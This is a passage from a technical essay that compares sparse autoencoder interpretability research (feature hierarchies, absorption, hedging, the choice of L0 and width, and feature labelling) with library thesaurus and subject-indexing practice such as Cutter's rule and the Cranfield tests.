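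The Matryoshka SAE performed only modestly worse, accounting for 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72% and taking about 50% longer to train. But the nesting doesn't solve the earlier problem of stability. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that it doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another run. The nesting also produces levels without linking the features across them. For example, Lily's feature comes later in the list than the one for female words, but nothing in the dictionary connects the two.

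*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the links between general and narrower features into the SAE itself. The SAE has a top level of general features, each with its own small SAE attached. The small SAE runs only if its general feature is active, and then selects a single narrower feature. The paper bases this design on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A corgi feature in this SAE could not fire unless its parent did, so the hard form of absorption is impossible between a parent and its own children.

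The guarantee covers the features' activity, not their meaning. One of the main examples is a general feature for marriage, whose narrower features include divorce and engagement. Neither is a kind, part or named instance of marriage, so a thesaurus would list both as related to marriage. The three still form a coherent topic, and someone browsing the dictionary might be glad to find them together.

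Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, let the links develop during training. They trained four dictionaries together, with 2,048 to 16,384 features, and assigned each feature to the most similar one in the next smaller dictionary. They repeated the assignment every 5,000 steps. An extra term in the loss pushed each parent's contribution to the reconstruction towards the sum of its children's:

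$$\Big\|f_p(x) - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c(x)\Big\|^2$$

Here $f_p(x)$ and $f_c(x)$ are the vectors that parent $p$ and child $c$ contribute, and $C(p)$ is the set of $p$'s children. Training also occasionally replaced a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's to make the two interchangeable.

One resulting tree starts with time in general and divides it into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch contains features for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for intervals such as morning and afternoon. This branch mixes different relations, since a morning is part of a day and "today" refers to a particular day, though a reader would still find the grouping sensible. Another tree puts a feature for the words "science" and "scientists" beside one for the names of disciplines such as biology.

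Luo and colleagues compared their trees with links they added afterwards to separately trained SAEs. Parents and children in their trees fired together more often, and a language model more often judged the links to be valid. The largest dictionary scored 0.922 on an absorption test (higher is better), against 0.844 for an ordinary SAE. But a child can still fire without its parent. The design also allows only one parent per feature, so a feature for pianos could go under keyboard instruments or stringed instruments but not both. It does leave the 20% of features with the weakest matches outside the hierarchy, which is better than forcing them into it.

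### A common test on images

Each of these groups judged success in its own way, so their results are hard to compare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, by Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), proposes seven requirements and applies them to six types of SAE. Its running example is a picture of tennis.

| Requirement | In the tennis example | How they measure it |
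|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can recognize what each feature stands for | Similarity among the images that activate the feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" | Whether the child's images resemble one another more than the parent's do |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" share a theme | Similarity between the children's strongest images |
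| Activation implication | If "tennis racket" fires, so does "tennis" | Share of the child's images on which the parent fires |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" usually fires at least as strongly as "tennis racket" | Share of images with both active on which this is true |
| Frequent refinement | "Tennis" often fires with something more specific | Share of the parent's images on which any child fires |
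| Conditional correlation | The stronger "tennis racket" is, the stronger "tennis" is | Correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The formula for activation implication is a conditional probability. Let $A_p(x)$ be 1 if parent $p$ is active on image $x$ and 0 if it isn't, and define $A_c(x)$ likewise for child $c$. Then

$$s_{ai}(p, c) = P\big[A_p(x) = 1 \mid A_c(x) = 1\big]$$

Absorption of the kind in the "short" example lowers this score. Conditional correlation detects a subtler failure. If $a_p(x)$ is the strength of the parent and $a_c(x)$ that of a child, then

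$$s_{cc}(p) = \rho\Big(a_p(x),\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c(x)\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, computed over the images on which at least one child is active. Suppose that on four images a parent's only child fires at 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the parent fires at 4, 3, 2 and 1. The parent is always active when the child is, so activation implication is a perfect 1. But the parent weakens as the evidence for the child grows, and the correlation is −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

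Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs with about 6,100 features on data from three image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors. One encoder, CLIP, was trained on pictures paired with captions. Of the six types of SAE, only Muchane and colleagues' comes with explicit links between features. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues linked two features if at least 90% of the narrower one's activity, weighted by strength, occurred when the broader one was also active. This is close to Sanderson and Croft's rule, but with a higher threshold. They then removed very small groups, features with too many children, and any direct link that a longer chain already implied. The Library of Congress entry for birds has a redundant link of this kind to vertebrates, because it also lists amniotes as a broader term and all amniotes are vertebrates.

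The table gives their results for CLIP, averaged over three runs. A depth of 2 means a parent and its children.

| Type of SAE | How it encourages structure | Features in the hierarchy | Greatest depth | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | It doesn't | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, by size | Nested dictionaries, as in Bussmann and colleagues | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
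| Matryoshka, by sparsity | Nested limits on how many features may fire | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues' SAE | Explicit parents and children | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | Features chosen one at a time | 0 | none | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies therefore have only two sizeable levels. This method found no hierarchy in the matching-pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. That SAE picks one feature, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next feature in what remains. Once it has picked "tennis", it is less likely to pick another feature with a similar direction, so parents and children seldom fire together.

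Even the ordinary TopK SAE produced children that were generally more specific than their parents and resembled their siblings, but the strengths of parents and children were poorly coordinated. The version nested by sparsity had the deepest hierarchy and broadly the best coordination. Bussmann and colleagues' version, which had done well on first letters, produced mainly abstract features on images, with little difference in generality between parents and children. Keeping "starts with S" intact evidently doesn't guarantee a good hierarchy of visual concepts.

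The design by Muchane and colleagues did worst on meaning. Its parent and child features fired together as intended, but the children were usually less coherent than their parents. For example, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most strongly activated one of its children had no visible theme. The design may suit text better than images, since Muchane and colleagues had reported meaningful hierarchies in a language model. Either way, the result shows that an SAE can satisfy the rule about activity without having a hierarchy of concepts.

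Soft absorption appeared in every method that produced a sizable hierarchy. Parent and child strengths were positively correlated on average, but each method had a substantial number of parents whose strength fell as their children's rose. The activation implication scores are less informative, because a 90% threshold had already selected most of the links for that property.

The best hierarchy may also be shallower than its number of levels suggests. About 1,700 of its features overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that both were active on more than half of the images that activated either. Some of the lower levels may therefore consist of near-duplicates. Features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but only slightly more specific after that. The hierarchies were similar in size across runs, but that doesn't show that the same links recurred.

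Grandien and colleagues also looked at individual groups. One puts various species under birds and divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also includes angels, presumably because of their wings. Another, for "pool", contains swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These pictures have little in common, but their captions share a word, and CLIP learned from captions.

A thesaurus editor would accept "rooster" as a narrower term under "chicken" but not "egg", because an egg is not a kind of chicken. The editor would also separate the two unrelated meanings of "pool". The running example, which treats a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, would fail too. Grandien and colleagues deliberately define their relation broadly enough to include it, but under ISO's rules tennis is an activity and a racket is a thing, so they are related terms rather than broader and narrower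 ones. A hierarchy could therefore meet all seven requirements and still contain many links that a thesaurus editor would reject.

### Whether thesaurus rules should bind a model

The rules matter in practice because people will act on the links. Suppose an auditor switches off a feature for weapons together with everything below it. This does roughly what the auditor intended if the hierarchy contains only kinds of weapon. But if it also contains aspects of the subject, such as soldiers, arms treaties and war museums, the auditor will have disabled a large part of the model's knowledge of history and politics.

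Mixed links also become less reliable when chained. Sanderson and Croft borrow an example in which a ship's captain is a profession and Captain Ahab is a ship's captain, but Ahab is not a profession. A program can avoid concluding that he is one if the thesaurus marks the second link as an instance, but not if the hierarchy has only one type of link.

ISO's rules describe how people define concepts, and a model may not follow those definitions. The "pool" group is a poor classification, but it shows that CLIP's encoder places swimming pools and billiard tables close together. A cataloguer who separated them without noting the change would improve the search page but hide that finding. ISO does allow some flexibility for context. For example, a thesaurus of domestic animals may list parrots under pets, since the only parrots it covers are pets. But ISO warns that such shortcuts cause trouble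 when people combine systems, and using an authority record to match features across dictionaries is a way of combining them.

The objection is right about evidence, but it doesn't justify calling every observed group a set of broader and narrower terms. A catalogue can record which features fire together, how often as a percentage, and in which collection of texts or images. It can separately record which concepts are broader than others, and only these links have to pass the thesaurus tests. For example, "pool" would keep its observed link to billiards, and the concept of billiards would be listed under games.

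The rule that a narrower feature implies a broader one needs similar care. For "short", the probe showed that the model represented the initial S, so the missing activation can fairly be called an SAE error. Suppose instead that a probe for birds detected nothing when a model processed text about penguins. A bird feature that didn't activate would then describe the model accurately, even though all penguins are birds. Checking the model's activations directly, as Chanin and colleagues did, is the best way to tell these cases apart, although a probe can miss information that the model represents in a form the probe can't detect.

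Separating hierarchical links from other links at the start takes extra work, but libraries have found that it is much harder to do later. *LCSH is to Thesaurus as Doorbell is to Mammal* (Spero, 2008) describes how the Library of Congress Subject Headings used only "see also" links until 1986, whatever the relation between the headings. The library then used a program to convert the links. It marked two headings as related if each pointed to the other, and as broader and narrower if only one did. Many one-way links were the result of inconsistent cataloguing, so the program created false broader and narrower terms, and a chain of them connected doorbells with mammals. More than twenty years later, staff had checked fewer than 40% of the converted records, and cataloguers who modelled new headings on old ones had copied some of the errors.

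## Granularity: how finely to divide and how many labels to apply

A cataloguer with a good hierarchy still has to decide how far down it to go. Birds divide into parrots, parrots into macaws, and macaws into species, but at some point another level stops being useful. The cataloguer must also decide how many terms to give each book. Librarians treat these as separate decisions, and call the narrowness of the terms specificity and the number of terms per item exhaustivity.

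Cleverdon, Mills and Keen, in *ASLIB Cranfield Research Project*, explain the difference with a report on drag on swept wings at high subsonic speeds. An indexer could describe it in any of these ways:

| Index terms | Exhaustive | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Drag; swept wings; high subsonic speeds | Yes | Yes |
| Aerodynamic characteristic; aerodynamic structure; flow condition | Yes | No |
| Drag; high subsonic speeds | No | No |

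The terms in the last row describe drag on aircraft structures in general because they don't mention wings, even though "drag" is as narrow as before. Leaving out a concept therefore always makes the indexing less specific, whereas an indexer can use broader terms and still cover every concept.

### Cutter's rule, recall and precision

The classic rule about specificity comes from the American librarian Charles Cutter, whose *Rules for a Dictionary Catalog* first appeared in 1876. He told cataloguers to enter a book under its own subject and not under a class that includes it. Dousa's *Categories in Charles A. Cutter's Systems of Subject Cataloging and Bibliographical Classification* gives the example of a book on the life and philosophy of Socrates, which belongs under "Socrates", while a general treatise belongs under "Philosophy". Cutter made an exception for subjects without an accepted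 name. A book on how fluids move through plants had to go under botany until the topic acquired a name. He also let cataloguers list a book under the general heading as well if they had room, but doing this for every book would have made the catalogue enormously longer.

Two measures show what such choices do to a search:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant items found}}{\text{all relevant items}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant items found}}{\text{all items found}}$$

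Suppose a library has 500 books on philosophy, 20 of them about Socrates. If cataloguers enter them all under "Philosophy", a reader can find every book on Socrates, but with a precision of only 4%. If they follow Cutter's rule and enter the 20 under "Socrates", precision is 100%. Suppose the reader also wants ten other books that each have a chapter on Socrates. With one heading per book, the search finds only 20 of the 30 relevant books, a recall of 67%. If cataloguers add a heading for every person a book discusses, the search might find all 30, along with 20 books that barely mention him, which would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 60%.

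More specific terms therefore tend to raise precision, and more terms per item tend to raise recall, but each change usually lowers the other measure. The best balance is an empirical question, and the Cranfield experiments, run at a college of aeronautics in England, were among the first serious attempts to answer it.

### What the Cranfield tests found about depth

Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, looks back on the experiments he led. In the first, indexers spent between 2 and 16 minutes on each paper in a collection of 18,000. Spending more than 4 minutes made no difference to whether searchers could find the paper. In a side experiment on 1,000 metallurgy documents, researchers cut the catalogue entries from an average of twelve per document to eight, five and then three. Recall fell and precision rose as entries were removed, the first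 experimental demonstration that the two trade off.

The second main experiment, in the 1960s, used only 1,400 documents but checked them far more thoroughly. Researchers who had recently published papers supplied 279 questions. Six students spent three months comparing the documents with the questions, and each researcher judged the possible matches for their own questions. The indexers chose an average of 33 single words for each document and graded their importance. Cleverdon's team could then search with only the 14 most important words, with 22, or with all 33. They also tried the words in the title (seven on average) and in the abstract (60).

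They scored each version by normalised recall, which rises as relevant documents come nearer the top of the results. The score improved steadily from seven terms to 33 and then dropped sharply at 60. Cleverdon and colleagues give the example of a question with two relevant documents. A search that required three matching terms found both at every level of exhaustivity, but it also returned ten irrelevant documents at the lowest level, 45 at the middle level and 60 at the highest. A stricter search with a different vocabulary found only one relevant document at the highest level and missed it at the lowest.

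The team also varied specificity by merging the original 3,150 words into broader groups, down to 310 in one version. The score fell from 65.00 with the original words to 61.17 after the third round of merging, a smaller loss than one might expect from discarding so many distinctions.

Cleverdon thinks the optimum of 33 terms is probably typical of science and technology but may not hold for, say, legal databases. *Aslib Cranfield research project*, the volume of results, concludes that nobody can state the best levels of exhaustivity and specificity in advance. Each system needs its own evaluation, and the subject field probably matters most.

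### Width and L0 as counterparts

An SAE's width resembles specificity because a larger dictionary has room for narrower features. Its L0 resembles exhaustivity because it is the average number of features each token receives, much like the number of index terms given to a document. No one designed these settings with libraries in mind, so the comparison needs checking.

For $N$ tokens and a dictionary of width $W$, the average number of tokens on which a feature fires is

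$$\frac{N \times \text{L0}}{W}$$

With an L0 of 50, one million tokens produce 50 million feature activations. A dictionary of 16,384 features averages about 3,050 tokens per feature, and one of 1,048,576 averages about 48. Real features vary enormously around these averages, and some never fire, but the difference shows roughly how much narrower the typical feature must be in the larger dictionary.

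An auditor might gain precision from narrower features. Suppose a concept occurs on 40 of a million tokens. A broad feature that fires on 3,050 tokens, including all 40, has perfect recall but a precision of 1.3%. A narrow feature that fires on 48 tokens, including 36 of the 40, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern librarians would expect, in which narrower labels raise precision and lower recall.

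The match is looser in other respects. The Cranfield indexers gave 33 terms to a whole paper, while an SAE may give 50 to a single token, so the exhaustivity of a passage is far greater than its L0. Width also combines fineness of division with breadth of coverage. A larger thesaurus may contain narrower terms for old subjects or terms for new ones, and a wider SAE likewise adds features for concepts that the smaller one missed. Width and L0 also interact. To keep the average at 3,050 tokens per feature in the larger dictionary, L0 would have to rise from 50 to 3,200.

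The most important difference is that library terms keep their meaning when the policy changes. If a library assigns three headings per book instead of twelve, the heading "Socrates" still means the same thing. In an SAE, changing the width or the L0 can change what the features represent.

### Feature splitting

When researchers widen a dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues traced a San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 data in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a subdivision that a person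 classifying base64 would probably not have thought of.

Wider dictionaries also reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. Their fitted curves imply that doubling the width cuts reconstruction error by about 8% to 12% when the number of active features is held constant.

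However, labels became less reliable. O'Neill and colleagues had one language model label each feature and another use the label to predict whether the feature would fire on unseen abstracts. The median correlation between prediction and outcome ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. It was higher for narrower dictionaries with fewer active features, probably because the labelling model recognizes coarse topics more easily. Their main comparison increased both width and the number of active features, from 3,072 features with 16 active to 9,216 with 64 active, so it can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

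Splitting also makes broad searches harder. Someone who wants everything about San Francisco needs one feature in the small dictionary but eleven in the large one, and has to know which eleven. Absorption is also worse in large dictionaries.

### Why narrow dictionaries are not simply coarser

Researchers could avoid splitting and absorption by keeping dictionaries small, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries have a different fault, which they call hedging. When an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of the missing concept into the feature for the other. A small dictionary is therefore unlike a short list of subject headings, which can be crude but still accurate.

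A small version of one of their artificial cases shows why training favours the mixture. The direction (1, 0) stands for wings and (0, 1) for being swept. The activation is (1, 0), an ordinary wing, on 30% of inputs; (1, 1), a swept wing, on 10%; and zero on the rest. The dictionary can hold only one feature, which reads and writes along a single direction.

1. If the feature points along (1, 0), it rebuilds ordinary wings perfectly. On swept wings it misses the second number completely, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.100.
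2. If the feature turns slightly, to (0.957, 0.290), it makes an error of 0.084 on ordinary wings and 0.445 on swept ones. The average is 0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 = 0.070.

The second feature represents wings less well but has a lower loss. Chanin and colleagues found that raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help in a case like this, because the feature fires on the same inputs either way. They also found that the effect can occur when neither concept includes the other. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other.

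To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it, and trained a second copy for just as long without the additions. If the old features had included parts of the new features' concepts, they should lose those parts once the new features were added. The researchers therefore measured how far the old features' directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance. On Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536 features, but it was much worse in the narrower dictionaries, especially at 4,096 features and below.

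One experiment added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192. The new feature came to represent links to stylesheets, the files that control how a web page looks. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links. One would expect this if the "rel" feature had been hedging, since "rel" can introduce other kinds of link too.

A thesaurus without a term for swept wings refers readers to "wings", whose meaning is clear. A narrow SAE may also have a feature best labeled "wings", but its direction partly represents sweep, which the label doesn't show. Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption will therefore tend to increase hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin and colleagues improved results on several tests by giving each inner dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next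 larger one, but both problems remained.

### When L0 is wrong

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a matter of preference. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for different types of SAE and favour the type with the lowest error at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2026) argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too high or too low damages the features.

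They built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 features each. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true features. At 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right. At 5, every one of its features was a mixture. An SAE that can use only five features to reconstruct data made from eleven does better if each one also includes a little of the features that usually occur with it. At that setting, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88, so the correct dictionary would have looked worse on the usual plots.

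Concepts that rarely occur together also cause problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might come to contain a negative component of Harry Potter because the two seldom appear together. An indexer limited to five terms may leave out something important, but the limit won't change what the term "French poetry" means.

There is no list of a language model's true features to check against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Features that share stray components are more similar than they should be, which raises this average. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. L0 values around 200 also gave the best results on a benchmark of more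 than 100 tasks that test how well a few features can detect a known concept.

This suggests that many published SAEs are too sparse, since L0 values below 100 are common on Neuronpedia. But 200 is not a universal target. The curve for one of the Gemma layers was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. L0 can also be too high. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in the earlier 128-feature test, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active, but only 23.4% with 50.

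### One correct depth, or one for each purpose

For libraries, the right depth of indexing depends on the collection and its users. Cleverdon illustrates this with a 1968 evaluation of MEDLARS, a search service for medical literature. One centre found 69.2% of the relevant papers with a precision of 40.7%, while another found 43.3% with a precision of 57.2%. When he added a penalty of 20 cents for each irrelevant paper to the cost of searching, the first centre was cheaper, at $1.42 per relevant paper against $2.13. But if readers want only 30 papers and any more are a nuisance, the first costs $5.30 per useful paper and the second $4.13. The figures are only illustrative, and they compare searches rather than depths of indexing, but they show that the better balance of recall and precision can depend on what readers want.

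Interpretability researchers might hope for an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. If a model has a fixed set of features, then it has a definite number of them, and a definite number are active at a time. The work on L0, the number of features active at a time, supports part of that hope, because an L0 that is far too low yields features that are bad for nearly every purpose.

Even so, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define the correct L0 for a particular distribution of training text, so it still depends on the collection. They also found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others in the same dictionary. If so, no single L0 is right for the whole dictionary. The evidence for one correct width is weaker still. The stitching experiments described earlier found no width that gave a canonical set of features, and widening a dictionary tends to reduce hedging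 but worsen absorption.

The most defensible approach is probably to fit L0 to the model and the text, and to choose a width that suits the purpose from among dictionaries wide enough to keep hedging low. A user who wants only a few labels per token doesn't need a sparser SAE, because the search page can show the ten strongest of 200 features, much as the Cranfield team indexed each document with 33 words and then searched on the 14 most important.

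People can have conflicting purposes for the same feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one project that removes information about language from text vectors, so that a search can match meanings across languages, and another that strengthens that information to make a model answer in a chosen language. Both projects need to isolate the same information.

The deciding test for auditing would be to measure how well the best feature at each dictionary width detects concepts of varying rarity, from fraud to a particular toxin. Researchers could calculate recall and precision on passages whose content is already known. If one width performed best for nearly all the concepts, that would be strong evidence for a correct width. If small dictionaries worked best for common concepts and large ones for rare concepts, auditors should keep several, as libraries keep both broad and narrow headings.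 Existing benchmark results combine many tasks into one curve, which could hide this difference. Auditors would also have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case.

Purity matters more for steering, which changes a model's output by turning features up or down. Turning up a mixed feature pushes the model towards several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in normal use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of controlling the output language in which an SAE-based method scored 42.3, while a simple direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5. The methods used different layers, so the SAE may not fully explain the gap. A fair experiment would steer towards the same concept at matched strength, using dictionaries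 of several widths and L0 values, and record both intended and unwanted changes. If a broad feature and a narrow one each produced only its intended change, the user could choose between them.

Circuit analysis is an attempt to trace how features at one stage of a model affect features at the next, so the lack of a correct width would matter most there. A circuit with eleven San Francisco features looks different from a circuit with one. Researchers could build both and use each to predict the effects of altering the model at an intermediate step. If both predicted well, the widths would be levels of description, like a street map and a road atlas. If the narrow features had different effects that the broad one could not predict, the finer division would be part of the mechanism, and a coarser catalogue would be wrong about the model even if readers found it convenient.

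## Names: controlled vocabulary and free description

The eleven San Francisco features in the largest Claude dictionary could all be labelled "San Francisco", or each could have its own description. A shared label helps someone find every feature about the city, but someone who wants to switch off one feature needs to know which of the eleven it is. Automated labels don't usually take both needs into account, because the labelling model is given only one feature at a time. Libraries keep controlled vocabularies because names chosen separately for each book make an unreliable index.

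### What a controlled vocabulary controls

In ordinary language, one concept can have several names, one name can stand for several concepts, and many names have no clear limits. A controlled vocabulary has a separate remedy for each problem. The labels about verbs and subjects in this table come from 722 hand-labelled features that McCann reanalysed. The scope note is invented.

| Problem | Library remedy | Applied to feature labels |
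|---|---|---|
| Several names for one concept | A preferred term, with cross-references from the other names | Prefer "promotes plural verbs", and send anyone who looks up "predicts plural verbs" there |
| One name for several concepts | A qualifier in brackets | "Transformers (electrical equipment)" and "Transformers (toys)" |
| A name with unclear limits | A scope note, which states what the heading covers | "Plural subjects": use for features that fire on a plural noun only when it is the subject of a verb |

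An editor who merges names has to be sure they are synonyms. In McCann's set, 18 features have the label "promotes plural verbs", 14 have "predicts plural verbs" and 9 have "promotes plural verb forms". All three labels probably mean that the feature makes plural verbs more likely, but an editor should check the features' effects before merging the labels.

Qualifiers work only when the ambiguity is in the word. They would have separated the swimming pools from the billiard tables in the image hierarchy's "pool" group. They can't help with the feature described earlier that fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and toy robots, because the feature itself is ambiguous and so needs several headings.

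The people who labelled the features in McCann's set also added notes to 70 of them, and 39 of these notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Notes on features labelled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific text and several languages. These notes resemble scope notes, but each describes a single feature, whereas a scope note defines a heading for everything filed under it. A catalogue needs a place for both, and an automated pipeline that keeps only the short label loses the notes about individual features.

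Search by meaning already makes many cross-references unnecessary, since a query for "predicts plural verbs" will also find "promotes plural verbs". It is less useful for counting features, such as those that promote plural verbs, because the labels it returns become gradually less similar to the query, with no obvious cutoff.

### One label on 101 features

The 722 features have only 235 different labels, an average of about three features per label. Most of the labels occur once, but 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision. The label "plural nouns" is used for 101 features.

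To measure it, suppose someone picks a feature at random and reveals only its label. The label's descriptive resolution is the amount of information it gives about which feature was picked:

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one feature among all $N$, and the sum is the average number still needed after reading the label.

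Take eight features, of which four have the label "plural nouns", two have "plural subjects", one has "he" and one has "she".

1. Picking out one feature from eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.
2. Half the time the label is "plural nouns", which leaves four candidates, or 2 bits. This adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit to the average.
3. A quarter of the time it is "plural subjects", which leaves two candidates, or 1 bit. This adds 0.25 bits.
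4. "He" and "she" leave nothing to find out, so they add zero.

The resolution is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits, or 58% of the maximum.

For the real set, the labels supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Even if the labellers had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels could have supplied at most 7.88 bits, so the small number of labels accounts for about 1.6 of the missing bits and their uneven use for the other 1.2.

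These figures need some caution. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M, with one duplicate removed, which would leave 746 features instead of 722. This difference of about 3% is too small to change the general picture. The choice of features matters more. The fifteen most common labels all concern the number or gender of nouns, pronouns or verbs, so the sample is concentrated in a narrow area of grammar, where one would expect many features to share a name. A random sample of the same size would probably show fewer collisions, but a complete dictionary contains far more features to name, which could produce more. McCann expects automated labels to collide more often than these human ones but has not measured them.

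The set also pools two models and many layers. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two models, and more than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers. Every catalogue entry gives the model and layer, so nobody would confuse a Pythia feature with a Gemma feature in practice. If the four "plural nouns" features in the small example were in four different layers, and the two "plural subjects" features in two, the label and layer together would supply all 3 bits. But location doesn't always help, because all ten features labelled "she" come from one place, as do all nine labelled "promotes plural verb forms".

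### When a shared label is correct

A librarian would object that headings are supposed to be shared. The heading "Birds" brings together all the library's books on birds, and each book's call number, which marks its place on the shelf, distinguishes it from the others. A feature also has a number, so its label doesn't have to identify it. McCann accepts part of this point, saying that a model may represent the same concept in several layers and that collision would then be "benign".

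One of McCann's two proposed corrections does not account for the distinction. It divides a label's detection score, which measures how well the label predicts when its own feature fires, by the number of features that share the label. The score of a "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.0094.

Good vocabulary control lowers the scores on both measures. If an editor merged the three labels about plural verbs, a search would find all 41 features under one name. But the descriptive resolution of the whole set would fall from 6.65 to about 6.56 bits, and the nine features that used to have "promotes plural verb forms" would have their scores divided by 41 instead of 9. An editor could also remove the penalty for shared labels by renaming the features "plural nouns 1" to "plural nouns 101", which would add no information about what any of them does. Both measures depend on whether labels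 are spelled differently, so labels score well for telling features apart, which feature numbers already do perfectly.

McCann's other proposal, discrimination scoring, depends on what the label means:

1. Find the features whose activity is most similar to that of the feature being tested. Similarity here is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which either fires.
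2. For each of these neighbours, choose one text on which only the tested feature fires and another on which only the neighbour fires.
3. Give a language model the tested feature's label and have it estimate, for each text, how likely the feature is to fire.
4. Count a success if the estimate is higher for the text that really activates the tested feature.
5. Repeat with several pairs of texts and average the results over all the neighbours.

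For example, if the feature for "the" in mathematics is labelled only "the", the judge has no reason to prefer its text to one from the feature for "the" in physics, so the score should be about 0.5. The label "the, in mathematics" should score close to 1. McCann's formula counts only strictly higher estimates, so a judge that gave both texts the same number would produce a score of 0. Counting ties as half a success would fix this. McCann estimates that using eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. Nobody has yet reported using the method on a large dictionary.

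Discrimination scoring checks whether a label is as specific as Cutter's rule requires. A feature that fires only on plural nouns in algebra should not have the label "plural nouns", even if that label predicts its activity well. But if two features in neighbouring layers fire on almost the same texts, a low score is only weak evidence against their shared label, because the few texts that separate them may do so by chance. The test is therefore most useful within a single layer, with nearly identical pairs left out.

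Librarians subdivide a shared heading when it covers too much, even if it is correct. The heading "plural nouns" covers 101 features, well above the twenty or so works at which Dewey's editors consider a new class. A cataloguer could keep the heading and add context from the labellers' notes, as in "Plural nouns – Algebra". A search for plural nouns would still find all 101 features, and a reader could see how they differ.

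### Choosing labels from a fixed list

Some early methods chose every label from a list instead of using free text. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image networks, used pictures in which people had outlined and named things such as objects and materials. It compared the outlined areas with the areas that activated a unit, and gave the unit the name whose outlined areas overlapped most. This makes labels easy to compare between networks, but a unit can't get a name that isn't on the list.

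Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, object that small lists assume that categories chosen by people suit a neural network, which nobody has established. They used a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia instead. For each of 64 neurons in a network that recognizes scenes such as kitchens and streets, they collected images that activated the neuron and images that did not. A program then searched the hierarchy for the class that best separated the two sets, using this measure:

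$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{activating images in the class} + \text{other images outside it}}{\text{all images}}$$

If 45 of 50 activating images contain a door and 40 of 50 other images don't, the class "door" has a coverage of 85%. Anyone can check why this method, called concept induction, chose a label, which is much harder when a language model writes one.

Fewer than two million classes could serve as labels, however, because a label had to be connected to an object that people had marked in the images. The program also linked objects to classes by exact spelling, which could cause errors with a word such as "crane", which may mean a bird or a machine, unless the class names had qualifiers.

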